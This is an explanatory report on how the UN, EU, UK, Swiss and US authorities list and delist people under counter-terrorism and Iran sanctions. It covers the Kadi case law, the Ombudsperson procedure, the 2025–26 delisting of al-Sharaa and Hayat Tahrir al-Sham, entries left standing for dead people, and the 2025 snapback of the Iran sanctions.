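The Commission argued more modestly that EU courts should stay out as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable chance to be heard. The Court found the UN's procedure "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental". A listed person could send a request for removal to a UN office called the Focal Point, but could not take part in the Committee's procedure or send a lawyer. Only the person's government could comment on the request. The Committee did not have to disclose its reasons or evidence, or explain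 a refusal, and any member could veto a removal.

The Court accepted that the EU may freeze a person's assets without a prior hearing, because a freeze depends on surprise. But the EU must give the person the grounds for the listing at the time or as soon as possible afterwards, and must then hear the reply. Security may justify withholding some material. If so, the judges must find ways to protect the source while still giving the person a fair procedure, because courts can review a listing even when the authorities cite terrorism.

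The EU had done none of this for Kadi or the foundation. It had not shown the evidence to the judges either, because the Council of the EU maintained that no court could examine it. The Court therefore annulled the regulation as it applied to the two of them, without deciding whether either had financed terrorism. Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reported that the annulment would become final only if the EU institutions failed to supply reasons within three months.

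### The clash with Article 103

The EU's founding treaties are international agreements, so Article 103 of the UN Charter puts a member state's Charter obligations above them. A member state that released a listed person's money because the EU Court of Justice had annulled the freeze would still be breaking the Charter. The Court did not dispute this. Its reasoning applies within the EU's legal order, where the founding treaty works as a constitution, and leaves member states to deal with the conflict with their Charter obligations. The law-journal article *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P* (2009) stated the result more bluntly than the Court had, concluding that the EU's core rights prevail over any international obligation, including UN resolutions.

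The judgment is weakest where it relies on states' freedom to choose how they carry out a listing, because Article 25 of the UN Charter does not let them leave a name off. The Court would reply that it had asked for a fair procedure and had not ordered the name's permanent removal. That reply works as long as the EU can supply the reasons and evidence. If the Committee refuses to share them, the EU has to breach either the UN Charter or its own law.

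The British government took the Charter argument furthest, claiming that Articles 25, 48 and 103 together shield whatever a state does to carry out a Chapter VII resolution, even from constitutional principles of EU law. One good practical reason for such a shield is that a common list stops money only if it is the same everywhere, because funds will move to whichever country releases them. If judges in Luxembourg may remove a name under their own constitutional standards, so may judges in every other UN member state, including some who answer to the government that shelters the listed person. The Security Council can weigh security against individual rights once, for everyone, and the Commission argued that the Court should presume it had done so. National judges also see only the evidence that other governments agree to show them, so they may strike down a well-founded listing because the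 state that proposed it will not give intelligence to a foreign court.

In the same judgment, the Court accepted a version of this argument for freezes within the EU. Kadi's side had questioned whether the EU had the power to adopt the regulation. The judges upheld that power, partly because separate freezes by each member state could distort trade and payments in the common market. But they did not let the need for a uniform freeze across the world override the right to a hearing.

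However, governments also enforce the list unevenly when they doubt that an entry is justified. The UN Security Council's *Thirteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Implementation Monitoring Team* (2012) describes "half-hearted compliance" by states that held a listed person's assets but did not consider the person a threat. A fair review can remove such entries, or give doubtful governments a reason to enforce them. Kadi's case also reduced uniformity less than the governments had feared, because the EU never released his money while the UN still listed him.

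### Relisting, and the demand for evidence

Within the three months it had, the Commission obtained a short summary of the reasons for Kadi's listing from the 1267 Committee, sent it to him in October 2008, received his comments in November and put him back on the EU list on 28 November. It did so without seeing the evidence behind the summary. The following year, the EU added a similar procedure to Regulation 881/2002, under which the Commission lists the person, sends them the UN's statement of reasons and reviews the decision if they object.

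Kadi sued again, and on 30 September 2010 the lower court, by then renamed the General Court, annulled the new listing as well. It held that the Commission had heard Kadi only as a formality, since it gave him a few unsupported allegations that he could not effectively rebut. But the freeze stayed in place, because an annulled regulation remains in force until any appeal is over, and the Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom all appealed.

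The Committee removed Kadi on 5 October 2012, after he applied through the UN's new Ombudsperson. His name had been on the list for almost eleven years. The EU took him off its own list the following week. The appeals went ahead anyway, and the Court of Justice dismissed them on 18 July 2013.

Under the 2013 judgment, the Commission must examine a listed person's objections carefully and impartially and, if necessary, ask the Committee for more information. In court, the burden is on the EU to prove that the reasons for the listing are well founded. The judges may look at secret material and decide whether the EU can withhold it from the person. They uphold the listing if at least one of the reasons is detailed enough, is supported by evidence and would justify the listing on its own.

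This test is easier for the EU to meet than the General Court's. The Court of Justice found that most of the allegations against Kadi were specific enough, including one about his part in founding a charity called Muwafaq and one about a bank in Sarajevo. But he had answered them in detail, and the EU had produced no evidence for any of them. The Committee's summary could not substitute for that evidence. The Monitoring Team had told the UN Security Council in 2012 that such summaries "are not necessarily intended to show the strength of the case".

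OFAC listed Kadi separately in October 2001 and kept him on the SDN List until November 2014, two years after the UN removed him.

### Other courts

Three rulings from London and Strasbourg reached similar results by different routes.

In *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, on 27 January 2010, the UK Supreme Court struck down part of the British order that implemented the Al-Qaida listings. The government had made the order under the United Nations Act 1946, which let ministers do what was "necessary or expedient" to apply Security Council decisions. The judges held that such general words did not allow ministers to take away a person's access to a court. Parliament could still do so in clear terms, which makes the ruling narrower than *Kadi*. Under the current law, the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a person on the UN list can ask the government to seek their removal from it and can challenge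 a refusal in court, but a British judge cannot remove the name directly.

The European Court of Human Rights decided *Nada v Switzerland* on 12 September 2012. Youssef Nada, an elderly man on the Al-Qaida list, lived in Campione d'Italia, a tiny Italian enclave surrounded by Switzerland. Switzerland applied the UN travel ban, so he could hardly leave his town for several years. The court held that Switzerland should have used the latitude it had to soften the ban for him, and that he had no effective remedy in Switzerland. The Monitoring Team thought that the unusual facts limited the ruling's reach, and that Nada might have lost if he had been able to ask the Committee for a travel exemption himself. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2253 (2015)* now allows listed individuals to request exemptions.

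*Al-Dulimi v Switzerland*, which the same court decided on 21 June 2016, arose from the Iraq sanctions. A UN committee had listed a man it described as a finance chief of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services, together with a company he ran, and Switzerland was preparing to confiscate their assets. The Swiss courts had refused to review the listing itself. The Strasbourg judges avoided a direct clash with Article 103 by interpreting the resolution as permitting judicial review, since it did not expressly forbid it. Switzerland could therefore have checked that the listing was not arbitrary without disobeying the Council. This approach requires less of a state than *Kadi* does, but the reasoning would not hold if the Council expressly banned review in a resolution.

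### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council had begun to change its procedures before the 2008 judgment, introducing the Focal Point in 2006 and published summaries of reasons in 2008. In 2009 the Monitoring Team advised the Committee to take the initiative from its critics and accept some form of independent review. That December, Resolution 1904 created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, was the first Ombudsperson.

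At first the Ombudsperson could only offer the Committee observations, and any member could veto a removal. Resolution 1989 of June 2011 made removal the default when the Ombudsperson recommends it. The sanctions on that person then end 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep the name or a member has the matter referred to the full Council for a vote. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays.

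In practice, asking for a vote is unattractive. The Monitoring Team could hardly imagine a member doing so unless at least nine Council members already thought the Ombudsperson was wrong and no permanent member sided with her. The member would also have to reveal intelligence to the governments that had just disagreed with it. By the end of 2012, no member had asked for a vote, and the Committee had accepted every recommendation made under the new rule. Some officials told the Team they felt the Committee had lost its role as the decision-maker.

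The case of Lionel Dumont, a French citizen, shows the steps in delisting. The Committee received his request on 28 December 2023, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). The Ombudsperson collected information from governments for six months, then spent four months in dialogue with Dumont, a stage that normally includes an interview in person. He submitted his report on 28 October 2024 and presented it to the Committee on 23 December. The Committee took Dumont off the list 60 days later, on 21 February 2025, as the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) announced. The process took just under fourteen months. For the three requests it refused between July 2024 and March 2025, the Committee decided on the day the Ombudsperson presented his report.

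The UN Security Council (2025) notified missions of another removal through the Ombudsperson on 9 June 2025. Only two requests were open in March, and one was still at the information-gathering stage, so the June removal was almost certainly the other, case 110.

In each case, the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. A person who once supported Al-Qaida can therefore succeed by showing a real break with it. The Ombudsperson does not rule on whether the Committee was right to list the person originally, and national courts do not bind the Ombudsperson. If a listing rests on a criminal conviction, the Ombudsperson looks at the information behind the conviction and the petitioner's answer to it (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2024).

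### Fewer requests succeed

By 28 March 2025 the Office had accepted 112 requests, and the Committee had decided 105 of them, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, the Committee had removed 67 individuals and 28 entities from the list. The June removal brings the number of successful requests to at least 73. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) and the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2021) give earlier totals for comparison.

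| Period | Requests decided | Granted | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to July 2016 | 62 | 50 | 12 | 19% |
| August 2016 to the 2021 report | 26 | 15 | 11 | 42% |
| The 2021 report to March 2025 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 59% |

The rising share of refusals does not necessarily mean that the Ombudspersons have become stricter. Many early petitioners had been on the list since 2001 or soon after, often on weak grounds, and the Monitoring Team noted in 2012 that almost all the cases in which a state held assets but saw no threat had ended in removal. The people who remained probably had weaker cases for removal, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

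The number of requests fell, and the Ombudsperson received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024. Richard Malanjum, a former Chief Justice of Malaysia, had taken up the post in January 2022 (European Sanctions' *New UN ISIL & Al-Qaida sanctions Ombudsperson appointed* (2022)). He thought many listed people, and some of their governments, did not know the procedure existed, and he spent part of 2024 explaining it in south-east Asia.

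### Critics of the remedy

The courts did not accept the Ombudsperson as a substitute for their own review. In 2010, when the Ombudsperson could only make observations, the General Court found the office inadequate. In 2013, the Court of Justice still held that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection, even though the stronger rule was in force and Kadi was already off the list.

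Ben Emmerson, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, reached a similar view in 2012. He wanted to abolish both ways of overturning a recommendation, give the Ombudsperson a term of at least three years and let her publish her decisions. He also wanted her to exclude information she found had been obtained by torture. The Monitoring Team agreed that such features were preferable in the abstract. But it told the Security Council that the existing design was perhaps the only one all its members would accept, and that in practice the recommendations were as binding as a court's judgment.

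The record to 2012 supports the Team on outcomes but does not resolve Emmerson's point about independence. The Team itself saw a difficulty with secret evidence, because an Ombudsperson cannot easily test a classified claim without revealing it to the petitioner. Nobody cross-examines the petitioner either. By March 2025 the Office had 22 standing arrangements with states for access to classified information, up from 12 in October 2012. Governments may still decline to answer, and in the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply.

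Malanjum's own criticisms concerned money and his status as a consultant, whose contract depended on approval of the budget. He wrote in 2024 that the UN Secretariat's measures had not resolved the structural problems behind the Office's lack of autonomy. During the UN's cash shortage, the Secretariat told him there was no money for a trip to one petitioner's country, so he cancelled the interviews and the Committee had to extend the deadline by two months. Slow translation delayed other reports. He submitted his resignation on 4 March 2025, effective 1 October.

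The procedure became more open in 2024, when resolution 2734 entitled petitioners to a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report instead of only a summary. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports whenever the Committee removes a name, though he recognised that governments might then share less information.

### The Focal Point for everyone else

The Ombudsperson serves only the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. About two-thirds of the names on the UN Consolidated List, including those on the Taliban and North Korea lists, are left with the Focal Point. This office in the Secretariat receives requests and passes them to the governments concerned and the relevant committee, but it makes no recommendation that takes effect by default. The Council expanded the Focal Point's procedures in resolution 2744 of July 2024, but each committee still decides by consensus, so a single member can keep a name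 on the list.

Most of the faults the Court of Justice found in the Focal Point in 2008 therefore still matter for these lists. A person on the North Korea list who wants a judge to examine the evidence must challenge the copy of the listing in the EU or another jurisdiction whose courts will hear the case. Winning there would release only the assets in that jurisdiction, and banks elsewhere would still have to apply the UN listing.

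## Removal from the lists: al-Nusrah Front and Syria's leaders, 2025 to 2026

Governments can take a name off the list without the Ombudsperson, and in 2025 and 2026 they did so for Syria's new rulers. Ahmed al-Sharaa had led al-Nusrah Front, Al-Qaida's affiliate in Syria, under the name Abu Mohammed al-Jawlani. In July 2016 he announced that the group no longer had ties to any outside body. In January 2017 the group created Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which the 1267 Committee treated as al-Nusrah Front under another name. HTS led the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Al-Sharaa became president, but governments that wanted to work with him still had to freeze his money.

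The UN, the United States and Britain removed al-Sharaa from their sanctions lists on 6 and 7 November 2025. The UN removed his organisation in February 2026, but the United States kept it on the SDN List for almost six more months.

### How governments take a name off

The surest way to remove a name is for the state that proposed it to request its removal. Under the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024), the American draft that became resolution 2734, the sanctions end 60 days after this "designating state" makes the request. Only the whole Committee or the full Council can stop the removal, as is also the case when the Ombudsperson recommends one. If several states proposed the name, all of them must support the request.

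Any other state may also request a removal, including the listed person's own. The Committee then decides by consensus as usual, though a member that objects must give its reasons. The state that proposed a listing therefore has far more power to end it than the country where the listed person lives.

The full Council can also remove a name by resolution, which takes nine votes and no veto. It removed al-Sharaa and his interior minister, Anas Khattab, this way on 6 November 2025, and Anadolu Agency (2025) reported that the US Treasury delisted both men the next day. A government with doubts about a removal can abstain from a Council vote, but in the Committee it has to join the consensus or block it.

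### Two timelines

| Date | Authority | Step | Time from the UN removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Al-Sharaa** | | | |
| 6 November 2025 | UN Security Council | Removed him by resolution | – |
| 7 November 2025 | OFAC | Removed him from the SDN List | 1 day |
| 7 November 2025 | FCDO | Removed him from the UK Sanctions List | 1 day |
| **Al-Nusrah Front (HTS)** | | | |
| 8 July 2025 | US State Department | Revoked its designation as a foreign terrorist organisation | 234 days before |
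| October 2025 | UK government | Ended its ban under British terrorism law | 4 months before |
| 27 February 2026 | 1267 Committee | Removed the entry, QDe.137 | – |
| 2 March 2026 | FCDO | Removed it from the UK Sanctions List | 3 days |
| 10 March 2026 | European Commission | Published a regulation, dated 9 March, deleting the entry | 11 days |
| 24 August 2026 | US State Department and OFAC | Ended its terrorist designation and asset freeze | 178 days |

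The United States appears twice in the second timeline because it had put two terrorist labels on HTS. The first, "foreign terrorist organisation", makes it a crime to support the group. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the memo revoking this label on 23 June 2025, two weeks before the revocation took effect. The second label, "Specially Designated Global Terrorist", carries the asset freeze under Executive Order 13224 and stayed in place for another thirteen months.

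During that time, a payment to a Syrian ministry might have counted as a payment to a blocked group, because HTS had a role in the government. OFAC's General License 25 authorised certain transactions of this kind, according to the OFAC text in Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026). Screening software would still have flagged HTS, leaving staff to decide whether the licence covered the payment.

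The State Department took Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism on the same day it delisted HTS (Jackson and Pitas, 2026, *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list*, Reuters). Removing Syria required 45 days' notice to Congress, which President Trump had given on 8 July. The government seems to have handled the two removals together, so HTS probably stayed on the SDN List for part of the summer because of the notice period.

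The 1267 Committee gave no reason for its own decision to delete the al-Nusrah Front entry. When the Committee deleted it, sixteen weeks after the Security Council had removed al-Sharaa from the list, the entry still described the group as "aligned with Al-Qaida" and cited him by his old name and UN number. The Council had last amended the text in November 2021. HTS and two sub-units were listed only as aliases in this entry, so deleting it removed them from the list too.

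Because British law follows the UN list automatically, the British freeze on al-Nusrah Front ended on Friday 27 February, although the group stayed on the published UK Sanctions List until Monday 2 March. The Turks and Caicos Islands Financial Services Commission notified firms of the removal on 4 March, in *Financial Sanction Notice 15 of 2026* (2026). Banks in the EU had to keep the group's assets frozen until the European Commission's regulation took effect.

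### Why the members stayed on the list

Each member of al-Nusrah Front on the UN list has their own entry, and the Committee decides on each entry separately. For years, a senior post in the group was enough to show a link to Al-Qaida. After February 2026, entries based on such a post referred to an organisation that was no longer on the list.

Some of al-Nusrah's members left because its leaders had broken with Al-Qaida, and a group of them founded Hurras al-Din, a new Al-Qaida branch in Syria. Automatically removing everyone from the lists would have unfrozen these members' money too, which is a good argument against it. But without an automatic rule, a fundraiser can remain under sanctions for having served an organisation whose former leader is no longer sanctioned.

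On 24 August 2026 OFAC removed HTS and more than 100 other people and entities from its list, according to Arnold & Porter's *A Tale of Two Sanctions Programs* (2026). It kept two men it had earlier designated in connection with HTS, but needed new grounds to do so. Baker McKenzie's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) identifies them as Sa'd al-Ka'bi, now listed for supporting Al-Qaida, and Jamal Zayniyah, now listed for acting for Hurras al-Din.

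The 1267 Committee made a similar change to the entry for Oumar Diaby, a Senegalese man who leads an armed group in Syria. Until October 2026 the entry linked his group only to al-Nusrah Front. Mr. Sanctions' *October 28, 2026* (2026) reproduces a Swiss record showing that the Committee added Al-Qaida itself and marked al-Nusrah as "formerly listed", so Diaby's listing no longer depends on a delisted group.

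### Three men and a Saturday

Two days before it amended Diaby's entry, the Committee removed three other men with ties to al-Nusrah. Shafi al-Ajmi, a Kuwaiti, had raised money for the group. Bassam al-Hasri and Iyad Khalil had led it in southern Syria and on the Syrian coast. Their last known locations on the list dated from 2016. All three stayed on the list for 239 days after the group came off.

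According to the UN press release in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), the designating state had asked for the removals under the 60-day rule. They took effect on 24 October, a Saturday, which suggests that the 60 days had run out. Sixty days earlier was 25 August, the day after the United States delisted HTS. The Committee did not name the state that made the request, but the dates suggest it was the United States. If so, OFAC had probably delisted the three men in its August round.

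The Committee kept updating al-Ajmi's entry until shortly before its removal. Kuwait released him from prison under a pardon in November 2023, and the Committee amended his details in August 2025 and again on 13 August 2026. Britain took 47 days to copy the first amendment, according to Global Sanctions' *UK administrative amendments to counterterrorism and Iran nuclear sanctions listings* (2025), and one day to copy the second, according to FCDO's *Sanctions Notice ISIL Da'esh and Al-Qaeda 14 August 2026* (2026).

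The UN announced the October removals by press release and e-mail on Monday 26 October. In Switzerland, where the UN's changes apply directly, the economics ministry's sanctions office updated its database on 27 October and backdated the removals to 24 October. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, forwarded the update on 28 October. A Swiss bank that waited for FINMA's message would have kept the affected accounts frozen for four days after the legal basis for the freeze ended.

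Britain also published a notice on 27 October, but it covered only Diaby and two others whose entries the Committee had amended the day before. The British freeze on the three removed men had already ended in law on 24 October. The EU needed another regulation, which it would have published in the first week of November at the pace of its other removals in 2026.

The British notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 27, 2026* (2026), also shows that some old data remained after the update. Diaby's British entry still gave al-Nusrah Front its old UN number, as though the group were on the list. The entry for Peter Cherif, a Frenchman now in custody in France, had placed him in Al-Mukalla, a port in Yemen. Officials changed the country but not the town, so his address became "Al Mukalla, France".

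### When one list has dropped a name and another has not

Suppose a German bank had frozen a trading company's account because HTS controlled the company. Once the EU delisted HTS in March 2026, the bank had to establish which law required each part of the freeze. It also had to check whether another listed person owned or controlled the company, since delisting HTS did not unfreeze that person's property. If there was no such person and the EU's Al-Qaida regulation was the only basis for the freeze, the company was entitled to its money.

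HTS stayed on the SDN List until late August. An American bank's branch in Frankfurt counts as American under US sanctions law, so it had to keep the company's property blocked unless a licence applied. A German bank could release the euros, but a dollar transfer would usually have to pass through a bank in the United States, which would have to stop it. For five months the company could have had a working account in Germany but no practical way to pay a supplier in dollars. The German bank also had reason to be cautious because of American pressure on foreign banks, which the case of Iran shows more fully.

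Even after the American delisting in August, a company once linked to HTS could remain blocked because of a shareholder such as al-Ka'bi. OFAC blocks any entity that is at least 50 percent owned by one or more blocked people, even if the entity itself is on no list. Removal also does not excuse earlier breaches. Katten's *The United States Removes Syria From the State Sponsors of Terrorism List* notes that the authorities can still pursue violations of the main US sanctions programme on Syria committed before it ended on 1 July 2025.

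The bank then has to update its own records. Baker McKenzie advised companies that had relied on General License 25 to consider updating their internal authorisations, policies and screening records. A name deleted from the official file may remain in a bank's internal blocklist or in an analyst's note on the customer's profile. Data suppliers also have reason to keep former entries, since some banks want to know that a customer was once under sanctions. The Swiss government's database keeps them too, showing the three men as "de-listed" with the date. If a bank's software treats such a record as current, the customer stays blocked although no government requires it.

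### The cost of a late release

A bank that loads a new listing late may commit an offence, whereas acting late on a removal exposes it, at worst, to a complaint or a claim from a customer who may have little money left to sue with. Official notices reinforce this difference. The FCDO notice that delisted al-Nusrah Front ends with instructions to freeze a designated person's funds, avoid dealing with them and report to OFSI, the UK Treasury's sanctions office. It also includes a warning of criminal penalties, but no instructions for releasing money. In its message of 28 October, FINMA likewise told banks to block and report assets, although half of the changes it announced were removals.

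Governments themselves show less of a bias. Britain took one day to publish the listings of Nabagala and al-Jaburi in spring 2026, and between one and three days to publish removals that year. The EU took six and nine days for the two listings, eleven for the removal of al-Nusrah Front, and probably twelve or more for a group of removals in May. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a difference of a few days matters little compared with the months or years the Committee or OFAC takes to decide on a removal.

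Some caution about releasing money is sensible because funds paid to a terrorist financier are unlikely to be recovered. A customer who waits too long does eventually get the money, but may go months without a salary. Governments can allow exemptions for food, rent and medicine, but they must first notify the Committee, which has three working days to refuse. Larger or unusual expenses require the Committee's explicit approval.

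Outdated names also burden banks, because each one keeps producing alerts that staff have to review. When OFAC removed 84 people and entities on 27 July 2026, the US Treasury noted that some of these old entries lacked enough information for effective screening.

### The dead on the list

On 21 May 2026 the Committee removed seven men from its sanctions list, including at least six whose entries described them as dead or reportedly dead (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries*, 2026).

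| Name | Listed | Death, according to the entry | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majeed Abdul Chaudhry | December 2001 | Reported, no date | 2010, 2019, 2022 |
| Mohammed Tufail | December 2001 | Reported, no date | 2010, 2019, 2022 |
| Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan | March 2012 | Reported, 1 October 2012 | 2021 |
| Hafiz Abdul Salam Bhuttavi | March 2012 | Confirmed, no date | 2021 |
| Aamir Ali Chaudhry | October 2012 | Reported, no date | 2019, 2022 |
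| Maulana Fazlullah | April 2015 | Confirmed, 13 June 2018 | 2019, 2023 |
| Abdul Rehman Makki | January 2023 | None | None |

A drone reportedly killed Khan, an Al-Qaida courier, less than seven months after he was listed, and he stayed on the list for more than thirteen years after that. Fazlullah, who led the Pakistani Taliban, stayed on it for almost eight years after his death, through two reviews. The Committee may not have had official confirmation of his death at the first review. Tufail would have been 96. Makki died in December 2024, but his entry still listed him as deputy leader of the militant group Lashkar-e-Tayyiba.

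The review rules are meant to identify such cases. Every twelve months the Monitoring Team sends the Committee a list of people reported dead, groups reported defunct, entries that lack identifying details, and names that have not been reviewed for three years. The Committee must then consider whether each listing is still appropriate. If no relevant government answers the Committee's questions for three years, the Chair may propose a removal.

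None of this removes a name by default, because the Chair's proposal still needs consensus and a review can end with the entry unchanged. Under the 60-day rule, a name does come off by default, but only if the designating state requests it, and few governments have much to gain from doing so for a dead man.

The Committee also has reason to hesitate because a report of a militant's death may be wrong, and his heirs may be on the list themselves. Under a separate rule for Osama bin Laden's assets, a state that wants to unfreeze any of them must ask the Committee, and any member has 30 days to object.

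Britain removed the seven the day after the Committee's decision on them, according to FCDO's *Sanctions Notice ISIL Da'esh and Al-Qaeda 22 May 2026* (2026). The Turks and Caicos regulator told its firms about the removals on 28 May. The EU's next amendment to its Al-Qaida list, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1211* (2026), is dated 2 June and probably deleted them.

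Other men stayed listed after their deaths. Isnilon Hapilon, a leader of the Abu Sayyaf Group in the Philippines, died in the battle for Marawi in October 2017. Almost nine years later, FCDO's *Sanctions Notice ISIL Da'esh and Al-Qaeda 20 August 2026* (2026) still included his entry, which gave his height, weight and date of death.

The United States began clearing out its own list in 2026. On 28 May, OFAC removed 76 old entries, including dead people and scrapped ships. One was an Iraqi whose name and aliases appeared in twelve forms, according to Shafaq News' *US lifts sanctions on Iraqi national in Treasury review* (2026). OFAC removed another 84 names in July, bringing the total for the two rounds to 160, less than 1 percent of the SDN List. It also opened an online portal on 29 June for people who want to apply for removal themselves, as Willkie's *OFAC removes 84 parties from sanctions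 list as part of modernization initiative* (2026) reports.

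## Iran, September 2025: states disagree on whether the sanctions exist

Governments disagree on whether the UN sanctions on Iran exist. When the 1267 Committee removed al-Nusrah Front from its list, they differed over when to do the same but agreed that the removal had happened. Since September 2025 the UN Secretariat has again published a list of 121 people and organisations linked to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and banks in the EU and Britain must freeze their money. Russia and China, two of the Security Council's five permanent members, maintain that the list has no legal basis. Many banks in countries that share this view still refuse to serve the listed people and organisations, mainly because of American law.

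### How the snapback clause works

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in resolution 2231. In January 2016 the Council ended the UN sanctions it had imposed on Iran since 2006. The resolution included a procedure for reimposing them, known as snapback.

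*Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, describes how the sanctions can return. A party to the JCPOA that believes another party is seriously failing to meet its commitments can complain to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve the matter. If that fails, the party notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day period begins. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote. The old sanctions return automatically unless the Council adopts such a resolution before the 30 days end.

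A permanent member can usually stop sanctions by vetoing the resolution that would impose them. Under the snapback clause, however, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto brings them back. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning if France, Britain or the United States voted against that resolution, or if it won fewer than nine of the fifteen votes. Both countries accepted this clause in 2015, when the Council endorsed the JCPOA unanimously. It was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme.

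The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the JCPOA. In a letter circulated by the UN (2020), it argued that resolution 2231 named it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not remove its right to use the clause. Thirteen Council members answered that the letter did not count as a notification, according to Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, declined to act while the matter was uncertain, so the UN list did not change. President Biden's government dropped the American claim in February 2021.

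### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the "E3") sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They wrote that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the JCPOA limit. Several hundred kilograms of it, enriched to as much as 60 percent, had been unaccounted for since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. The E3 had offered to extend resolution 2231 temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Negotiations continued into September without a result.

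| Date in 2025 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The E3 notify the Council | The thirty days begin |
| 8 September | South Korea, as Council president, proposes continued sanctions relief | No vote yet, because talks continue |
| 19 September | The Council votes on South Korea's draft | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | The Council votes on a Russian and Chinese draft to extend resolution 2231 to 18 April 2026 | 4 for, 9 against, 2 abstentions |
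| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The thirty days end | The Secretariat treats six earlier resolutions as back in force |

Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, according to Security Council Report's account of the first vote and its *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). Guyana and South Korea abstained both times. Each draft received only four votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it. Official statements date the return of the sanctions to either 27 or 28 September, because 8 p.m. in New York is midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

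### Whether the notification counted

According to the UN's record of the 19 September debate, the British representative argued that the clause requires only that a JCPOA participant notify the Council of an issue it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". On this view, which the United States shares, the sanctions returned because the E3 had given that notice and the Council had then failed to continue the relief. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) summarises the accompanying argument that resolution 2231 remains in force and only its paragraphs suspending the sanctions have lapsed. France added in July 2026 that the resolution was meant to end only once the nuclear issue had been settled.

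Opponents argue that the E3 had lost the right to send a notification. In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) wrote for China, Iran and Russia that the E3 had themselves stopped performing their commitments and had not completed the JCPOA's dispute procedure. An earlier joint letter accused the E3 of siding with the United States after its withdrawal and of keeping national sanctions on Iran. If the notification was void, the thirty days never began, and resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on schedule on 18 October. Iran's Foreign Ministry also cites the two September votes as proof that the Council never agreed on the notification's validity.

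The wording of the clause favours the E3. The clause depends on what the notifying state believes. Once that state has notified the Council, the sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief. The Council does not have to agree that the notification was justified, so the divided votes do not help Iran. The events of 2020 are also a weaker precedent than Iran suggests, because the United States had announced its withdrawal from the JCPOA and the E3 never did.

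Iran has a better argument about the dispute procedure. The E3 began that procedure in January 2020 but later suspended it, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a suspended complaint was enough to support a notification five years later. The E3 had also kept sanctions that the JCPOA required them to lift in October 2023, citing Iran's own breaches.

No court automatically decides such a dispute. The Security Council or the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding. Each government therefore acts on its own reading of the resolution.

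### 121 names return to the file

On 28 September 2025 the Secretariat announced that it had restored 43 individuals and 78 entities to the UN Consolidated List, which it had declined to do five years earlier (AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025). It also reinstated the website of the 1737 Committee, which oversees the Iran sanctions and is named after a 2006 resolution. The 121 restored names probably account for most of the list's growth between March 2025 and November 2026.

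Iran's ambassador protested the same day in a letter published by the UN (*Letter dated 28 September 2025*, 2025). He argued that resolution 2231 gives the Secretariat no authority to declare old resolutions back in force, and that its staff had broken their Charter duty of impartiality by siding with the E3. But the Secretariat could not have stayed out of the dispute, because leaving the names off the list would have meant acting on Iran's reading.

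The EU moved much faster than it did for Hamidah Nabagala. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* appeared in the Official Journal on Monday 29 September, the first working day after the sanctions returned. *The EU reimposes nuclear related sanctions on Iran*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists six legal acts in the package, four of which took effect that day. EU officials had known the likely date for a month, and two member states had started the process.

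Britain added more than 70 Iranian names under its autonomous sanctions on 29 September and reapplied the 121 UN designations on 1 October, according to the UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran*. Switzerland listed some of the same UN-designated names on 12 December, eleven weeks after they returned to the UN list, according to the Swiss economics ministry's sanctions office, SECO (2025). Swiss law normally adopts UN listings automatically, so the Swiss freeze may have applied earlier.

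The thirty days also gave the listed people and companies notice that a freeze was probably coming. This mattered less for those already under American or European autonomous sanctions, but the others had a month to empty their accounts.

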